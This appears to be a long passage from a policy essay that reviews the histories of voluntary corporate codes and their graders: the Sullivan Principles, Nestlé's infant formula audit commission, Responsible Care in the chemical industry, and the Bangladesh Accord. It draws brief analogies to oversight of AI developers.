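A bad grade seems to have had little effect on share prices, according to studies that Seidman cites. But head offices tied local managers' bonuses to the grades. An officer of Reader's Digest said that some executives wanted a top grade for moral reasons, but "all needed the highest rating for business reasons". The AI Safety Index isn't backed by similar business pressure, because no law or investment rule specifies what a pension fund must do when a developer gets an F.

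### What changed for the workers

In 1985 the signatories that reported employed 62,656 people in South Africa, about 40 per cent of them white. The country had roughly 30 million people, so even a perfect code would have directly reached very few of them.

If their own reports are right, the companies made real changes in their workplaces. All but one said they had desegregated their facilities, and all said they paid equal wages for equal work. Three failed the minimum pay requirement. One new signatory had to give its lowest-paid workers a 25 per cent raise to meet it. Some companies also used their influence outside their workplaces. A group of signatories on the East Rand, near Johannesburg, lobbied the education minister, and a technical college there opened to students of all races.

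Promotion went much more slowly. According to Sethi and Williams's figures, quoted by Seidman, 3 per cent of supervisors were black, Asian or "Coloured" (the government's term for people of mixed race) in 1977, and 16 per cent were in 1993. In the year to mid-1985, black employees filled 18 per cent of supervisory vacancies, down from 26 per cent the year before. Arthur D. Little suggested that the recession had put more experienced supervisors on the market. Seidman found no evidence that signatories had narrowed the gap between average black and white wages.

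In the same year, the companies' spending on community projects roughly tripled to 25.6 million rand, partly because a weak rand made dollar donations look bigger. The increase also fits Seidman's account, in which managers learned that donations counted heavily towards their grades and competed to pay for classrooms and ambulances. A manager could write a cheque just before the reporting year ended, while training a black supervisor took years and might upset the white staff. Even Marzullo complained that the system gave points for new classrooms but not for qualified teachers to staff them.

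The grading was also relative, so a company that gave the same share of its payroll as the year before could lose points if others gave more. This got a lot of money out of the companies, more than $78 million by 1983 according to Huber, but nobody checked what the money achieved. Seidman's figure of just over $15 million up to June 1985 must be too low, since the Ninth Report's education and community totals come to nearly $20 million for one year.

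The companies had little power over the apartheid laws. In the year to June 1985, signatories negotiated with officials for 462 employees who had no legal right to live with their families near their work, and got permission for 343. Another 1,148 were still waiting. In 1986 the government abolished the pass laws, which controlled where black people could go, but it still required segregated public facilities and denied black people the vote. The companies kept paying taxes to that government, and the code never stopped them from selling to its army.

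### Whether the code gave companies a reason to stay

Black trade unionists in South Africa called the Principles "corporate camouflage". Multinational Monitor, an American magazine critical of big business, argued in 1985 that signing defused public anger and protected companies from the economic retaliation that others faced. On this view, the code let a company respond to questions about whether it should be in South Africa by pointing to workplace conditions, such as desegregated canteens.

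North Carolina's records show how a passing grade could protect a company from divestment. At the end of 1985, the state's funds held shares or bonds worth about $1.7 billion in 54 companies that did business in South Africa. A bill in the legislature would have made the state sell all these holdings. The state treasurer objected to the cost, and the committee studying the bill recommended a milder rule that exempted any company with a passing grade. In April 1986, that rule would have applied to about five companies, and the committee expected the number to keep falling, perhaps to zero.

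The code made it much easier for a legislature to act against apartheid without much effect on most of the companies in South Africa. But North Carolina might not have sold everything if the code hadn't existed. The treasurer would still have objected, and the state might have done nothing. Parker-Hannifin, the only one of the five companies that had not signed, signed before the end of the year.

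Defenders of the code replied that leaving would hurt the people it was meant to help. "Corporate presence is better than corporate absence," Marzullo wrote, and he thought the signatories were changing the minds of white South Africans. Seidman points out that nobody tested this claim. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, praised the companies' record, but he put their share of total investment in South Africa at about 1 per cent and called them "not a large influence", according to a 1986 digest by the U.S. State Department. This weakens both sides' arguments, because it suggests that American companies were too small either to prop up apartheid or to reform it by good example.

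The defenders had a stronger case about jobs and about what happened to a business after its American owner sold it. Reid Weedon, who ran the grading at Arthur D. Little, described a local manager who had raised his company's grade from the bottom to the top. The next day, its American parent announced that it had sold the business to a South African conglomerate. The new owners told him to stop running it "as a charitable institution".

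Some activists went further and called Sullivan himself a sellout. *Black Power in the Boardroom*, an article in *Enterprise & Society*, treats that label as too narrow and connects his code with a wider effort to win power for black people inside American companies. His record supports this. He had voted for withdrawal in 1971, and he told critics of the code, "I'm not here to keep American companies in South Africa." The more serious problem was that companies could use his code to defend staying there, even though that was not his aim.

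### The attempt to make the code law

Sullivan did not think a voluntary code was enough. "Companies have no social conscience; they have balance sheets," he testified in September 1981, when he asked Congress to make the Principles compulsory, with inspections in South Africa and penalties for companies that refused.

The signatories fought making the Principles law. A Ford executive called one bill a "bureaucratic monstrosity", and General Motors said the Principles were more impressive because they were voluntary. In March 1984, with a bill before Congress that would have made much of the code law, Shultz urged companies that had not signed to do so "without delay". Huber thought the State Department hoped to make the law unnecessary by getting everyone to sign. Officials seem to have been counting on the voluntary code to reduce demand for law, an effect that researchers have since tested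 for in experiments.

In 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The act banned new American investment in South Africa and loans to its government, and blocked many kinds of trade. It also required American companies with more than 25 employees there to follow a code of conduct nearly identical to the Sullivan Principles. But the North Carolina Legislative Research Commission found that this requirement carried no penalty and called it "essentially unenforceable". Companies probably still had more to fear from a failing grade under the Sullivan Principles, which could drive away shareholders, than from breaking the legal code.

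### Sullivan's deadline and the companies' reply

In 1985 Sullivan said he would call on American companies to leave South Africa if it did not end apartheid within two years. The South African government refused him a visa during those two years. The deadline passed on 31 May 1987, and three days later he asked the nearly 200 American companies still there to leave within nine months. He also wanted a trade embargo and an end to diplomatic relations.

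When Sullivan urged U.S. companies to leave South Africa, he still called the Principles "a catalyst for change". But *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes him as saying that the "main pillars of apartheid" were still standing. He said he had agonised over what would happen to black workers, and he hoped companies would sell to owners who would treat them fairly.

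The same day, a council of 104 chief executives from signatory companies rejected Sullivan's call to leave South Africa. They regretted the call and promised to follow his code for as long as they did business there, though each company would decide for itself whether to stay. Allan Murray, the head of Mobil, said the companies owed Sullivan a great debt but would now have to apply the code without him. Sullivan said, "Well, they kept the Ten Commandments without Moses," when a reporter asked whether that was possible.

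Sullivan's influence is hard to separate from the other reasons companies left South Africa. More than a hundred had already sold their businesses there in the 18 months before his announcement. General Motors and IBM both announced their departures in October 1986, and General Motors had made no profit there since 1982. Companies also cited the unrest, the new sanctions and the slow pace of reform. Divestment laws in American states and cities added to the pressure, and Sullivan's deadline, public since 1985, may have too.

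Withdrawing from South Africa did not always end a company's sales there. General Motors and IBM arranged for the new owners of their operations to keep selling their products. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Warns Withdrawal of U.S. Firms in S. Africa Could Snowball*, Coca-Cola planned to sell its business there to black South Africans, and Kodak planned to close completely and give its 466 workers severance pay.

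Sullivan could withdraw his endorsement but not the grades companies had received under his code. North Carolina's draft law, for example, required only that a company had signed the code and passed Arthur D. Little's assessment. Under a rule like that, a company could ignore Sullivan and still satisfy its investors by following his code. He would have had more leverage in 1987 if investors had agreed from the start to stop accepting the grades once he withdrew his endorsement. Axon's ethics board had a similar weakness, since the company could continue with a new council after the members resigned.

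The scheme declined after Sullivan left. Williams, who then joined its board, describes how it lost funding, independence and public attention. By 1993 only 50 companies took part, though many others had left the country. The monitoring ended in 1994, the year of South Africa's first democratic election.

Looking back, Sethi and Williams concluded that companies should treat such standards as compulsory and let outsiders check whether they comply. Seidman was more sceptical of codes. She argued that the companies accepted stricter rules only because activists kept demanding complete withdrawal, which made Sullivan's demands look moderate. That seems right, and it means the people who called his code camouflage helped it work as well as it did. In 1999 Sullivan published a new code for companies worldwide, which asked them to set up internal reporting but did not provide for an outside grader.

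## Nestlé's infant formula audit commission

In 1982 the Swiss food company Nestlé, facing a boycott that many American churches supported, set up a commission to judge whether it was keeping a promise about how it sold infant formula in poor countries. Edmund Muskie, a former US senator and secretary of state, chaired the commission, and its members included clergy, doctors and scientists. Unlike Sullivan, who had to negotiate the wording of his code with the companies he was grading, the commission applied a code that governments had adopted at the World Health Organization (WHO), so Nestlé could dispute what the code meant but could not rewrite it.

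### The boycott of 1977

Infant formula is safe only if parents can afford enough of it and have clean water to mix it with. Many families in poor countries had neither the money nor the clean water. Companies gave new mothers free samples, and by the time these ran out, the mothers' own milk had often dried up, so they had to buy formula. Parents short of money tended to over-dilute it, and babies became malnourished or caught infections. Multinational Monitor reported an estimate by UNICEF's director, James Grant, that a million babies a year died from taking formula. That figure covered every manufacturer, not just Nestlé.

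The British charity War on Want described the problem in *The Baby Killer* in 1974, and a Swiss group published a translation called *Nestlé Kills Babies*. Nestlé sued the group for libel and won. But the judge imposed only a nominal fine and criticised the company's marketing, according to *The Build Up to the Nestlé Boycott*, a history by the campaign group World Alliance for Breastfeeding Action.

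The boycott began on 4 July 1977 at the Newman Center, a Catholic student centre at the University of Minnesota. Its organisers founded the Infant Formula Action Coalition (INFACT) and chose Nestlé because it was the largest formula producer. Minnesota Historical Society's *Action for Corporate Accountability* puts Nestlé's share of the formula market in poor countries at 60 per cent, while EBSCO puts it at 50. INFACT wanted Nestlé to stop advertising formula to the public, giving free supplies to hospitals and mothers, employing "milk nurses" to promote it, and marketing it through health workers. The National Council of Churches, which represents many American Protestant and Orthodox denominations, endorsed the boycott in November 1978.

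### The WHO code and Nestlé's promise

The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes on 21 May 1981. The World Alliance for Breastfeeding Action's *Taking on Goliath* reports that 118 governments voted for it and only the United States voted against. The code bans advertising to the public, samples for mothers, and pictures of babies on labels. Companies may donate formula to hospitals only for infants who need a substitute for breast milk. The code isn't legally binding, but it calls for governments to pass laws and for companies to follow the code even without such laws.

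Nestlé supported the WHO code immediately, then waited for countries to pass national laws, but few did. By the end of 1983, only 25 of the WHO's 157 members had their own codes, according to McGraw-Hill's *Nestle The Infant Formula Controversy*. On 16 March 1982, Nestlé announced that it would apply the WHO code in countries that had not acted. Frantz (1982), an executive at Nestlé's American subsidiary Stouffer, wrote to critics that this removed "all doubt" about the company's cooperation, and asked organisations to repeal their boycott resolutions.

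The WHO code covers all breast-milk substitutes, but Nestlé's instructions to its managers covered only infant formula. *Response by Nestle to the WHO Code on Breast-Milk Substitutes* (1982) pointed out that the instructions left out Nestlé's weaning cereals and canned milks, which companies often marketed as early supplements to breast milk. INFACT's director, Douglas Johnson, at first welcomed the change of policy, according to Multinational Monitor (1982), but by July the magazine reported that the policy had begun to lose credibility.

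### How the commission worked

Along with the new instructions, Nestlé announced a plan for an "ethics audit committee" of two prominent clergymen, two paediatricians or health scientists, and a chair of international standing. In May 1982 this became the Nestlé Infant Formula Audit Commission, which had grown to eleven members by 1988. Nestlé set it up through its Coordination Center for Nutrition, the Washington office that ran its campaign against the boycott. *Nestle Boycott*, an article in the Christian magazine Sojourners, says that Nestlé paid all the commission's costs and that the company's publicity staff distributed the commission's findings. Greenwald, a lawyer on the commission's staff, came from Muskie's law firm.

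The commission could investigate any allegation that Nestlé had broken a country's own code or, where there was none, the WHO code. Under the original plan it would report its findings to Nestlé, the complainant and the country's health ministry. It could recommend action but not order it.

Bates College's *Nestle Infant Formula Audit Commission (NIFAC)* describes the commission's papers, which fill 222 boxes. The commission seems to have numbered complaints by year. File 82-60 concerns a gift in Singapore, and file 84-101 concerns supplies and samples in India. If the numbers ran in sequence, the commission handled at least 60 complaints in its first year and more than 100 in 1984. It sent preliminary determinations on complaints, produced quarterly reports and sometimes held press conferences. This procedure was much more regular than any Axon's ethics board had.

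The commission did not look for violations itself. At a Nestlé press conference on 14 October 1982, Muskie said it could not give the company a clean bill of health in the field "because we do not monitor the field" (Millar, 1982, *Nestle Claiming New Reforms*). INFACT did monitor the field, and that same day it announced 30 violations in eight countries. The commission, which Nestlé paid for, therefore needed evidence from INFACT, which was trying to punish Nestlé.

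### Free formula, from complaint to instruction

Free supplies were one of INFACT's original complaints in 1977. Hospitals that received plenty of free formula had little reason to encourage breastfeeding, and mothers went home dependent on a product they might not be able to afford. The 1981 code limited donations, but INFACT's October 1982 list still included free samples and promotion in hospitals.

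That month the commission gave Nestlé a long list of recommended changes to its instructions, and Nestlé issued a revised version. Staff could now provide free or cheap formula only for children who could not breastfeed. They could no longer employ "mothercraft nurses", another name for milk nurses, or routinely give health workers samples for their own children. Johnson told Millar that the changes "make us very happy", but added that the instructions still fell short of the code.

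Five months was quick for a new body, and the revised instructions were clearly stricter. It was less clear whether sales staff obeyed them. Bates College has a 1983 complaint file about mothercraft nurses in Malaysia, opened after Nestlé had told its managers not to employ any. The complaint may have been mistaken, but the commission had no inspectors in Malaysia to check.

The new rule on supplies also didn't specify who would decide which children could not breastfeed, or how many such children a hospital could plausibly have. So if a hospital asked for enough formula for every newborn, a sales representative could deliver it and say he had relied on the doctors' judgement.

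Other changes took longer. The Harvard Crimson's *Behind the Boycotts* (1983) complained that Nestlé had taken about two years to remove baby pictures from its tins and had only just announced plans for warning labels.

### Why the churches disagreed

Nestlé understood how much the boycott benefited from church support. Rafael Pagan, who ran the Coordination Center, proposed to "strip the activists of the moral authority" they gained from religious allies. The company bypassed the church representatives on the International Nestlé Boycott Committee, which negotiated for the boycott's member organisations, and approached the heads of denominations. It said church leaders had examined internal documents about its marketing policy. Meanwhile, it refused to meet the boycott's leaders.

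The United Methodist Church, one of the largest American denominations, had a task force that negotiated with Nestlé. Its chair, J. Philip Wogaman, was also treasurer of the Muskie commission (Nicoll, 2002, *Wogaman, J. Philip oral history interview*). The task force reported to the church several times between 1982 and 1984, so Methodists were deciding how far to trust Nestlé partly on the advice of an officer of a body that Nestlé funded.

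Wogaman doesn't seem to have been a pushover. The interview covers his disagreements with Muskie, Muskie's temper, and Nestlé's abuses in Thailand and elsewhere. Serving on the commission probably taught him more about the company's conduct than he could have learned from outside. But the church would have been better placed to use that knowledge if someone else had led its task force.

The new arrangements persuaded several organisations. In a resolution, the teachers' union AFT, which was reconsidering its support for the boycott, cited the revised instructions and called the commission independent. Sojourners says some church and labour groups dropped out after Nestlé promised to follow the code, weakening the boycott.

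The campaigners who stayed complained mainly that Nestlé paid for the commission and that the commission accepted some lax readings of the code. But the World Alliance for Breastfeeding Action, a critic of Nestlé, acknowledges that the commission pressed the company to revise its instructions and demanded senior executives' attention.

Both camps could see that Nestlé was changing, but they seem to have disagreed about why. Churches that trusted the commission thought the company had begun to act in good faith and deserved some credit. INFACT thought Nestlé was conceding as little as it could to split the boycott, and would stop making concessions once the pressure ended. Some churches also kept monitoring Nestlé themselves. Bates College lists a September 1984 report on the United Methodist social action board's own monitoring of the company.

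### The settlement of 1984

In October 1983 Pagan declared the boycott over. INFACT was then starting a new campaign against Taster's Choice coffee, Nestlé's most important product in American supermarkets. In Boston it recruited 450 volunteers, who collected 60,000 signatures in three months, and it pressed supermarket managers to take the coffee off their shelves.

Johnson had worked out that the boycott only had to cost Nestlé, the world's largest food company, more than the company gained by ignoring the boycott's demands. INFACT estimated that gain at $40 million a year. The costs to Nestlé included lost sales, extra advertising, the expense of fighting the boycott and senior managers' time.

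In December the boycott committee named four changes it still wanted: health warnings on labels, fuller information for doctors and mothers, an end to personal gifts for health workers, and free supplies only for infants with a medical need. Nestlé finally agreed to negotiate with the committee, and UNICEF helped settle what the code required. On 25 January 1984 the two sides signed a joint statement suspending the boycott. The copy of the statement that Wedgeworth and Frantz (1984) exchanged praises UNICEF's help and does not mention the Muskie commission.

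The committee ended the boycott for good on 4 October 1984, after a survey of ten countries found that Nestlé was not yet complying fully but was making a good-faith effort. The United Church of Canada (1984) celebrated the campaign's success and called Nestlé the industry leader in compliance. European groups were less pleased, because the January agreement didn't cover Western Europe.

Under the final agreement, the boycott committee would keep watching Nestlé and help the commission investigate complaints. But the two sides still could not agree on which infants "have to be fed" on formula, so they left the definition to governments, with advice from the WHO and UNICEF. Nestlé also said that no single company could end the practice of sending mothers home from hospital with packs of formula. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made much the same argument about safeguards that their rivals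 don't adopt.

### The boycott resumes

In May 1986 the World Health Assembly passed a resolution asking countries to end free supplies of formula to hospitals, but Nestlé continued to provide them. INFACT had by then turned to campaigning against nuclear weapons, and the staff who wanted to stay with infant formula had left to form Action for Corporate Accountability. Its investigators came back from poor countries with photographs and video of clinic storerooms full of free formula.

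The new group relaunched the boycott on 4 October 1988, exactly four years after the first one ended, and extended it to American Home Products. The Minnesota Historical Society dates the relaunch to 1989, but the Los Angeles Times (1988) covered the announcement at the time. Johnson, who chaired the group, said Nestlé had broken the 1984 agreement.

A month later the commission cleared Nestlé, concluding that the company had supplied free formula only for mothers who needed it and had not meant to promote sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nestle's Not 'Dumping' Formula, Panel Finds*. Muskie said that the agreement did not require Nestlé to end these supplies and that the 1986 resolution applied only to governments. If the World Health Assembly wanted manufacturers to stop, he said, "it should say so". Janice Mantell, the campaign group's director, replied that the resolution clarified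 the original agreement and that Nestlé should accept it.

Muskie was right about whom the resolution addressed, but Mantell's reading fits the 1984 settlement better, because Nestlé and the boycott committee had left this question open and said they would welcome clarifications from the WHO and UNICEF. Muskie read the agreement as a lawyer would read a contract, looking for the least it required of his client. That was odd for a commission that included clergy and that Nestlé had first described as an ethics committee. A commission making a moral judgment might have asked whether the supplies still discouraged mothers from breastfeeding, which was the reason for limiting them.

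The finding was useful to Nestlé. In March 1989 the public relations firm Ogilvy & Mather offered Nestlé a plan to counter the boycott called "Proactive Neutralization", which included an "early warning system" to learn what activists were planning. The firm's chief executive, John Margaritis, said in Multinational Monitor's *The Ogilvy & Mather Flak Machine* (1989) that Nestlé rejected the plan because it thought its record was strong enough, "having never been in violation".

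The commission dissolved itself in 1991, and the boycott continued after it closed. Bates College lists complaints from that year about lobbying in Europe and the Philippines, so the commission still had work to do.

### The commission's authority and the threat of a boycott

Muskie and Greenwald (1986), in *The Nestle Infant Formula Audit Commission as a Model*, claimed that the commission was "instrumental in settling the controversy". The claim has some merit. For most of the first boycott Nestlé would not talk to its organisers, and the commission let the company accept some of their criticisms without appearing to give in to them. The commission also turned general complaints into precise instructions, which a boycott can't easily do. Greenwald told The Harvard Crimson that Nestlé had held half the market in Singapore and that its share fell sharply when it reformed its practices there.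 He worked for the commission, but if he was right, the changes were substantive.

The timing suggests that the boycott mattered more than the commission. The commission had existed for about a year and a half when the boycott committee listed its four remaining demands, all on matters the code already covered. Nestlé settled within two months, while INFACT's volunteers were outside supermarkets and UNICEF was present at the talks. After the boycott ended, the commission went four years under the same chairman without resolving the dispute over free supplies.

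Other factors complicate this comparison. Free supplies were probably the hardest problem, since rival companies gave them too, and INFACT's split left fewer people to collect evidence. But the commission could never make Nestlé do anything expensive, and it seems to have got results mainly when ignoring it would have prolonged the boycott.

The campaigners could have preserved some of that pressure in 1984. Sojourners criticized the agreement for lacking any real means of enforcement. The agreement might have set a date for ending free supplies, made UNICEF the judge of whether Nestlé had met it, and provided for the boycott to resume if Nestlé had not. Nestlé would then have had a reason to settle the definition quickly. The campaigners instead had to rebuild a boycott from scratch, after many of their volunteers had been told they had won.

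### Compliance since 1991

The code has slowly become law in many places. *Violations of the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (2022) reports that 144 countries, about three-quarters of the WHO's members, have adopted at least some of its provisions. It also calls formula marketing "ubiquitous" and says companies' tactics have become more sophisticated and manipulative. *Old Tricks, New Opportunities* (2021) describes how companies violated the code during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both papers cover the whole industry, so they don't show that Nestlé is worse than its competitors.

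British Methodists later tried to influence Nestlé as investors. In 2005 the church's ethical investment committee advised that it could not rule out owning Nestlé shares, because the company had responded to campaigns and to talks with investors, according to the Methodist Church's *A Review of Nestlé and Breast Milk Substitutes Marketing* (2015). The committee thought further talks could deal with the remaining problems, and the church's finance board bought shares.

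In 2010 Nestlé relaxed its instructions to allow advertising of milk for children over one, even under the same brand name as its formula for newborns. The campaign group Baby Milk Action (2015) argued that the church's decision to invest and engage had led to this change. Five years of talks with a shareholder did not prevent the change, but the order of events doesn't prove that the church's decision caused it, since Nestlé might have changed the rule anyway.

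## Voluntary codes in chemical plants and clothing factories

It is hard to tell how much the audit commission changed Nestlé, because there was no similar company without one. The American chemical industry offers a better test because, from 1989, some of its companies followed a voluntary code and others did not, and federal law made most sizeable plants in both groups report their toxic emissions. Clothing brands can be compared before and after 2013. For years they relied on private audits of their suppliers' factories, until a building collapse in Bangladesh that year led many to sign a contract that trade unions could enforce.

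### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at a careless firm could also hurt firms that had been careful.

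The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but not results. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

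Each company assessed its own progress once a year. Its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Supporters hoped informal pressure would be enough. Companies met often, so the better ones could embarrass the worse ones in private and show them how to improve. Sceptics expected bad companies to join for the sake of their reputation and change nothing.

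### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested these predictions on emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

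The firms that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more for their size and line of business. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but members improved more slowly than non-members after joining. From 1990, the average non-member's yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

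Comparisons like this can mislead, because companies chose whether to join. Suppose firms with old plants, which are expensive to clean up, were the keenest to join because they most needed a better reputation. They would have improved slowly with or without the code, so it would be wrong to blame the code. The comparison can also make the code look better than it is, if firms that already planned to clean up joined to get credit for it. The American Chemistry Council says its members' rate of worker safety incidents is almost three times better than that of the chemical business overall. That may be true, but large and well-run companies could have been safer before they joined.

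One remedy is to compare each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. When King and Lenox did this, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But few firms changed status after 1990, so the test relied on few cases. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the code had not helped than that it had done harm.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried a different remedy, instrumental variables. This method uses something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no direct effect on the plant under study. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but would not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. If emissions at the Louisiana plant still differ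 from those at similar plants whose owners had less reason to join, the code is a more likely explanation.

They applied this to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so membership set a plant back by roughly four years.

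The exact figure may be unreliable. The earlier version of the paper, which used fewer plants and measured pollution relative to the number of employees, mostly found no difference between the two groups. The method also works only if firms do not carry improvements from one plant to another. If Dow's engineers devised a cleaner process in New Jersey and used it in Louisiana, the comparison would be misleading. But neither pair of researchers found that members cleaned up faster than other companies, which was the purpose of the pollution code.

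### Fewer accidents, and the effect of outside certification

The programme did better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. A reportable accident is one that kills somebody or puts at least three people in hospital, according to their presentation of the work, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* Using instrumental variables, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was 0.66. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

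Self-interest probably explains much of why the same programme reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, so a manager who learns a safer method from another member has good reason to use it. Routine emissions mostly harm people outside the company. The code seems to have worked where it showed companies how to do something they already wanted to do. The safety benefit may also have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant safety advantage for members between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up.

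Li and colleagues also describe how campaigners exposed the lack of outside checks. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only about 19 plants answered all nine. The association introduced a form of peer review in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

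In 2002 the association decided to require every member to obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members have to renew the certificate every three years. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King cites a federal report as evidence that his study with Lenox helped the programme "achieve its promise".

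Later research gives little sign that certification did this. Two studies compared how members and non-members changed after 2005, to account for trends affecting the whole industry. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The studies could have missed a small benefit, but they should have detected a large one.

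The most likely reason is that the auditors examined companies' procedures rather than their emissions. The American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance* describes the checks as audits of "management systems", meaning a company's procedures for setting goals and reviewing them. A plant with good procedures and high emissions could pass. The auditors have to meet the council's own criteria, and they do not visit every site. According to *Responsible Care® and the American Chemistry Council*, an account by the member company Kuraray, certification has to cover only 30 per cent of a company's American sites, including its headquarters. More visits might have helped, but auditors could not enforce a pollution limit because the code did not set one. An AI developer's safety framework has the same weakness if it lets the company decide how much risk is too much.

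King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute has twice sent its own assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. There were fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and they competed less, so self-regulation was easier for them. Still, King and Lenox think that having a regulator in the background made a large difference, and they suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders".

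### Social audits and two disasters

Western clothing brands seldom own the factories that make their clothes. After campaigners exposed sweatshop conditions in the 1990s, many brands wrote codes of conduct for their suppliers and asked for proof that the suppliers followed them. The usual proof is a social audit, in which a factory, or a brand that buys from it, pays a private firm to inspect the site, often for only a day or two. The auditors walk through the building, look at wage and working-time records, interview some workers and write a report, which normally stays confidential. Under some standards, a factory that passes also gets a certificate it can show to customers.

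A clothing factory that knows when auditors are coming can unlock its fire exits for the visit and prepare false records. Workers may not talk freely with their managers nearby. An auditing firm that fails too many factories may lose business to a more lenient competitor.

Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, burned down on 11 September 2012, killing more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian firm RINA had certified it under SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions. RINA had left the inspection to a local subcontractor. Many of the workers died behind barred windows and locked exits. A Pakistani court concluded in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire, but the factory still should not have been certified, since workers need a way out however a fire starts.

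Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, and a bank in the building sent its staff home, but factory managers called their workers in. Auditors had inspected at least two of the factories. Those running the audit scheme said, correctly, that social auditors were not there to test a building's structure, but this meant that a factory could pass its audit in a building at risk of collapse.

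The best evidence on how much it matters who pays an auditor comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many plants to hire an auditor. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random selection of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more honestly, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show which mattered most. Unlike Responsible Care's certificates, the audits were also backed by a numerical limit and a regulator that could act on the results.

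### The Bangladesh Accord

Three weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with a group of clothing brands. More than 200 brands eventually joined. Signing was voluntary, but the Accord was a binding contract for the brands that signed. It required them to get their suppliers to repair dangerous factories by set deadlines, and to negotiate prices and other terms that let the suppliers afford the repairs.

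| | Typical social audit | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspectors | The factory or a brand, which also pays | An office that brands and unions govern jointly and brands fund |
| What the inspectors examine | Records, working areas and some workers' accounts | Structure, wiring and fire protection, with engineers |
| What the public can read | Usually nothing, or that the factory holds a certificate | Inspection reports and repair plans for named factories |
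| What can follow a breach | The factory may lose its certificate or a customer | Brands must stop buying from a factory that refuses repairs, and unions can take a brand to arbitration |

Unlike a church or campaign group that criticises an AI developer, IndustriALL and UNI were parties to the agreement, so they had somewhere to take a dispute if a brand broke it.

According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), unions began a case against one fashion brand in July 2016 and against another that October. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* explains that both cases concerned whether the brands had made suppliers meet the repair deadlines and had given them terms they could afford. In September 2017 the three arbitrators ruled that they could hear the claims. Both brands settled before the hearing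 planned for March 2018, so the arbitrators never decided whether either had broken the agreement.

IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) reports that one of the brands agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers. When the unions filed that case, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished its repairs, and every one had at least one high-risk hazard. A year later, one factory had gone from about 50 per cent of its repairs to more than 90, although many others were still near 50. This account comes from the unions that brought the case, but they and the brands jointly told the arbitrators in June 2018 that both brands had met their settlement terms.

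Companies rarely pay after being accused of breaking a promise that no law required them to make. But the remedy was slow, taking about two years, and the $2 million was fairly small, at no more than about $13,000 per factory. The unions also depended on free work by the law firm Covington & Burling. The arbitrators kept the two brands' names secret to balance public and private interests. Although the unions got a legal remedy, this secrecy weakened moral accountability, because shoppers and investors could not blame or avoid companies they could not identify.

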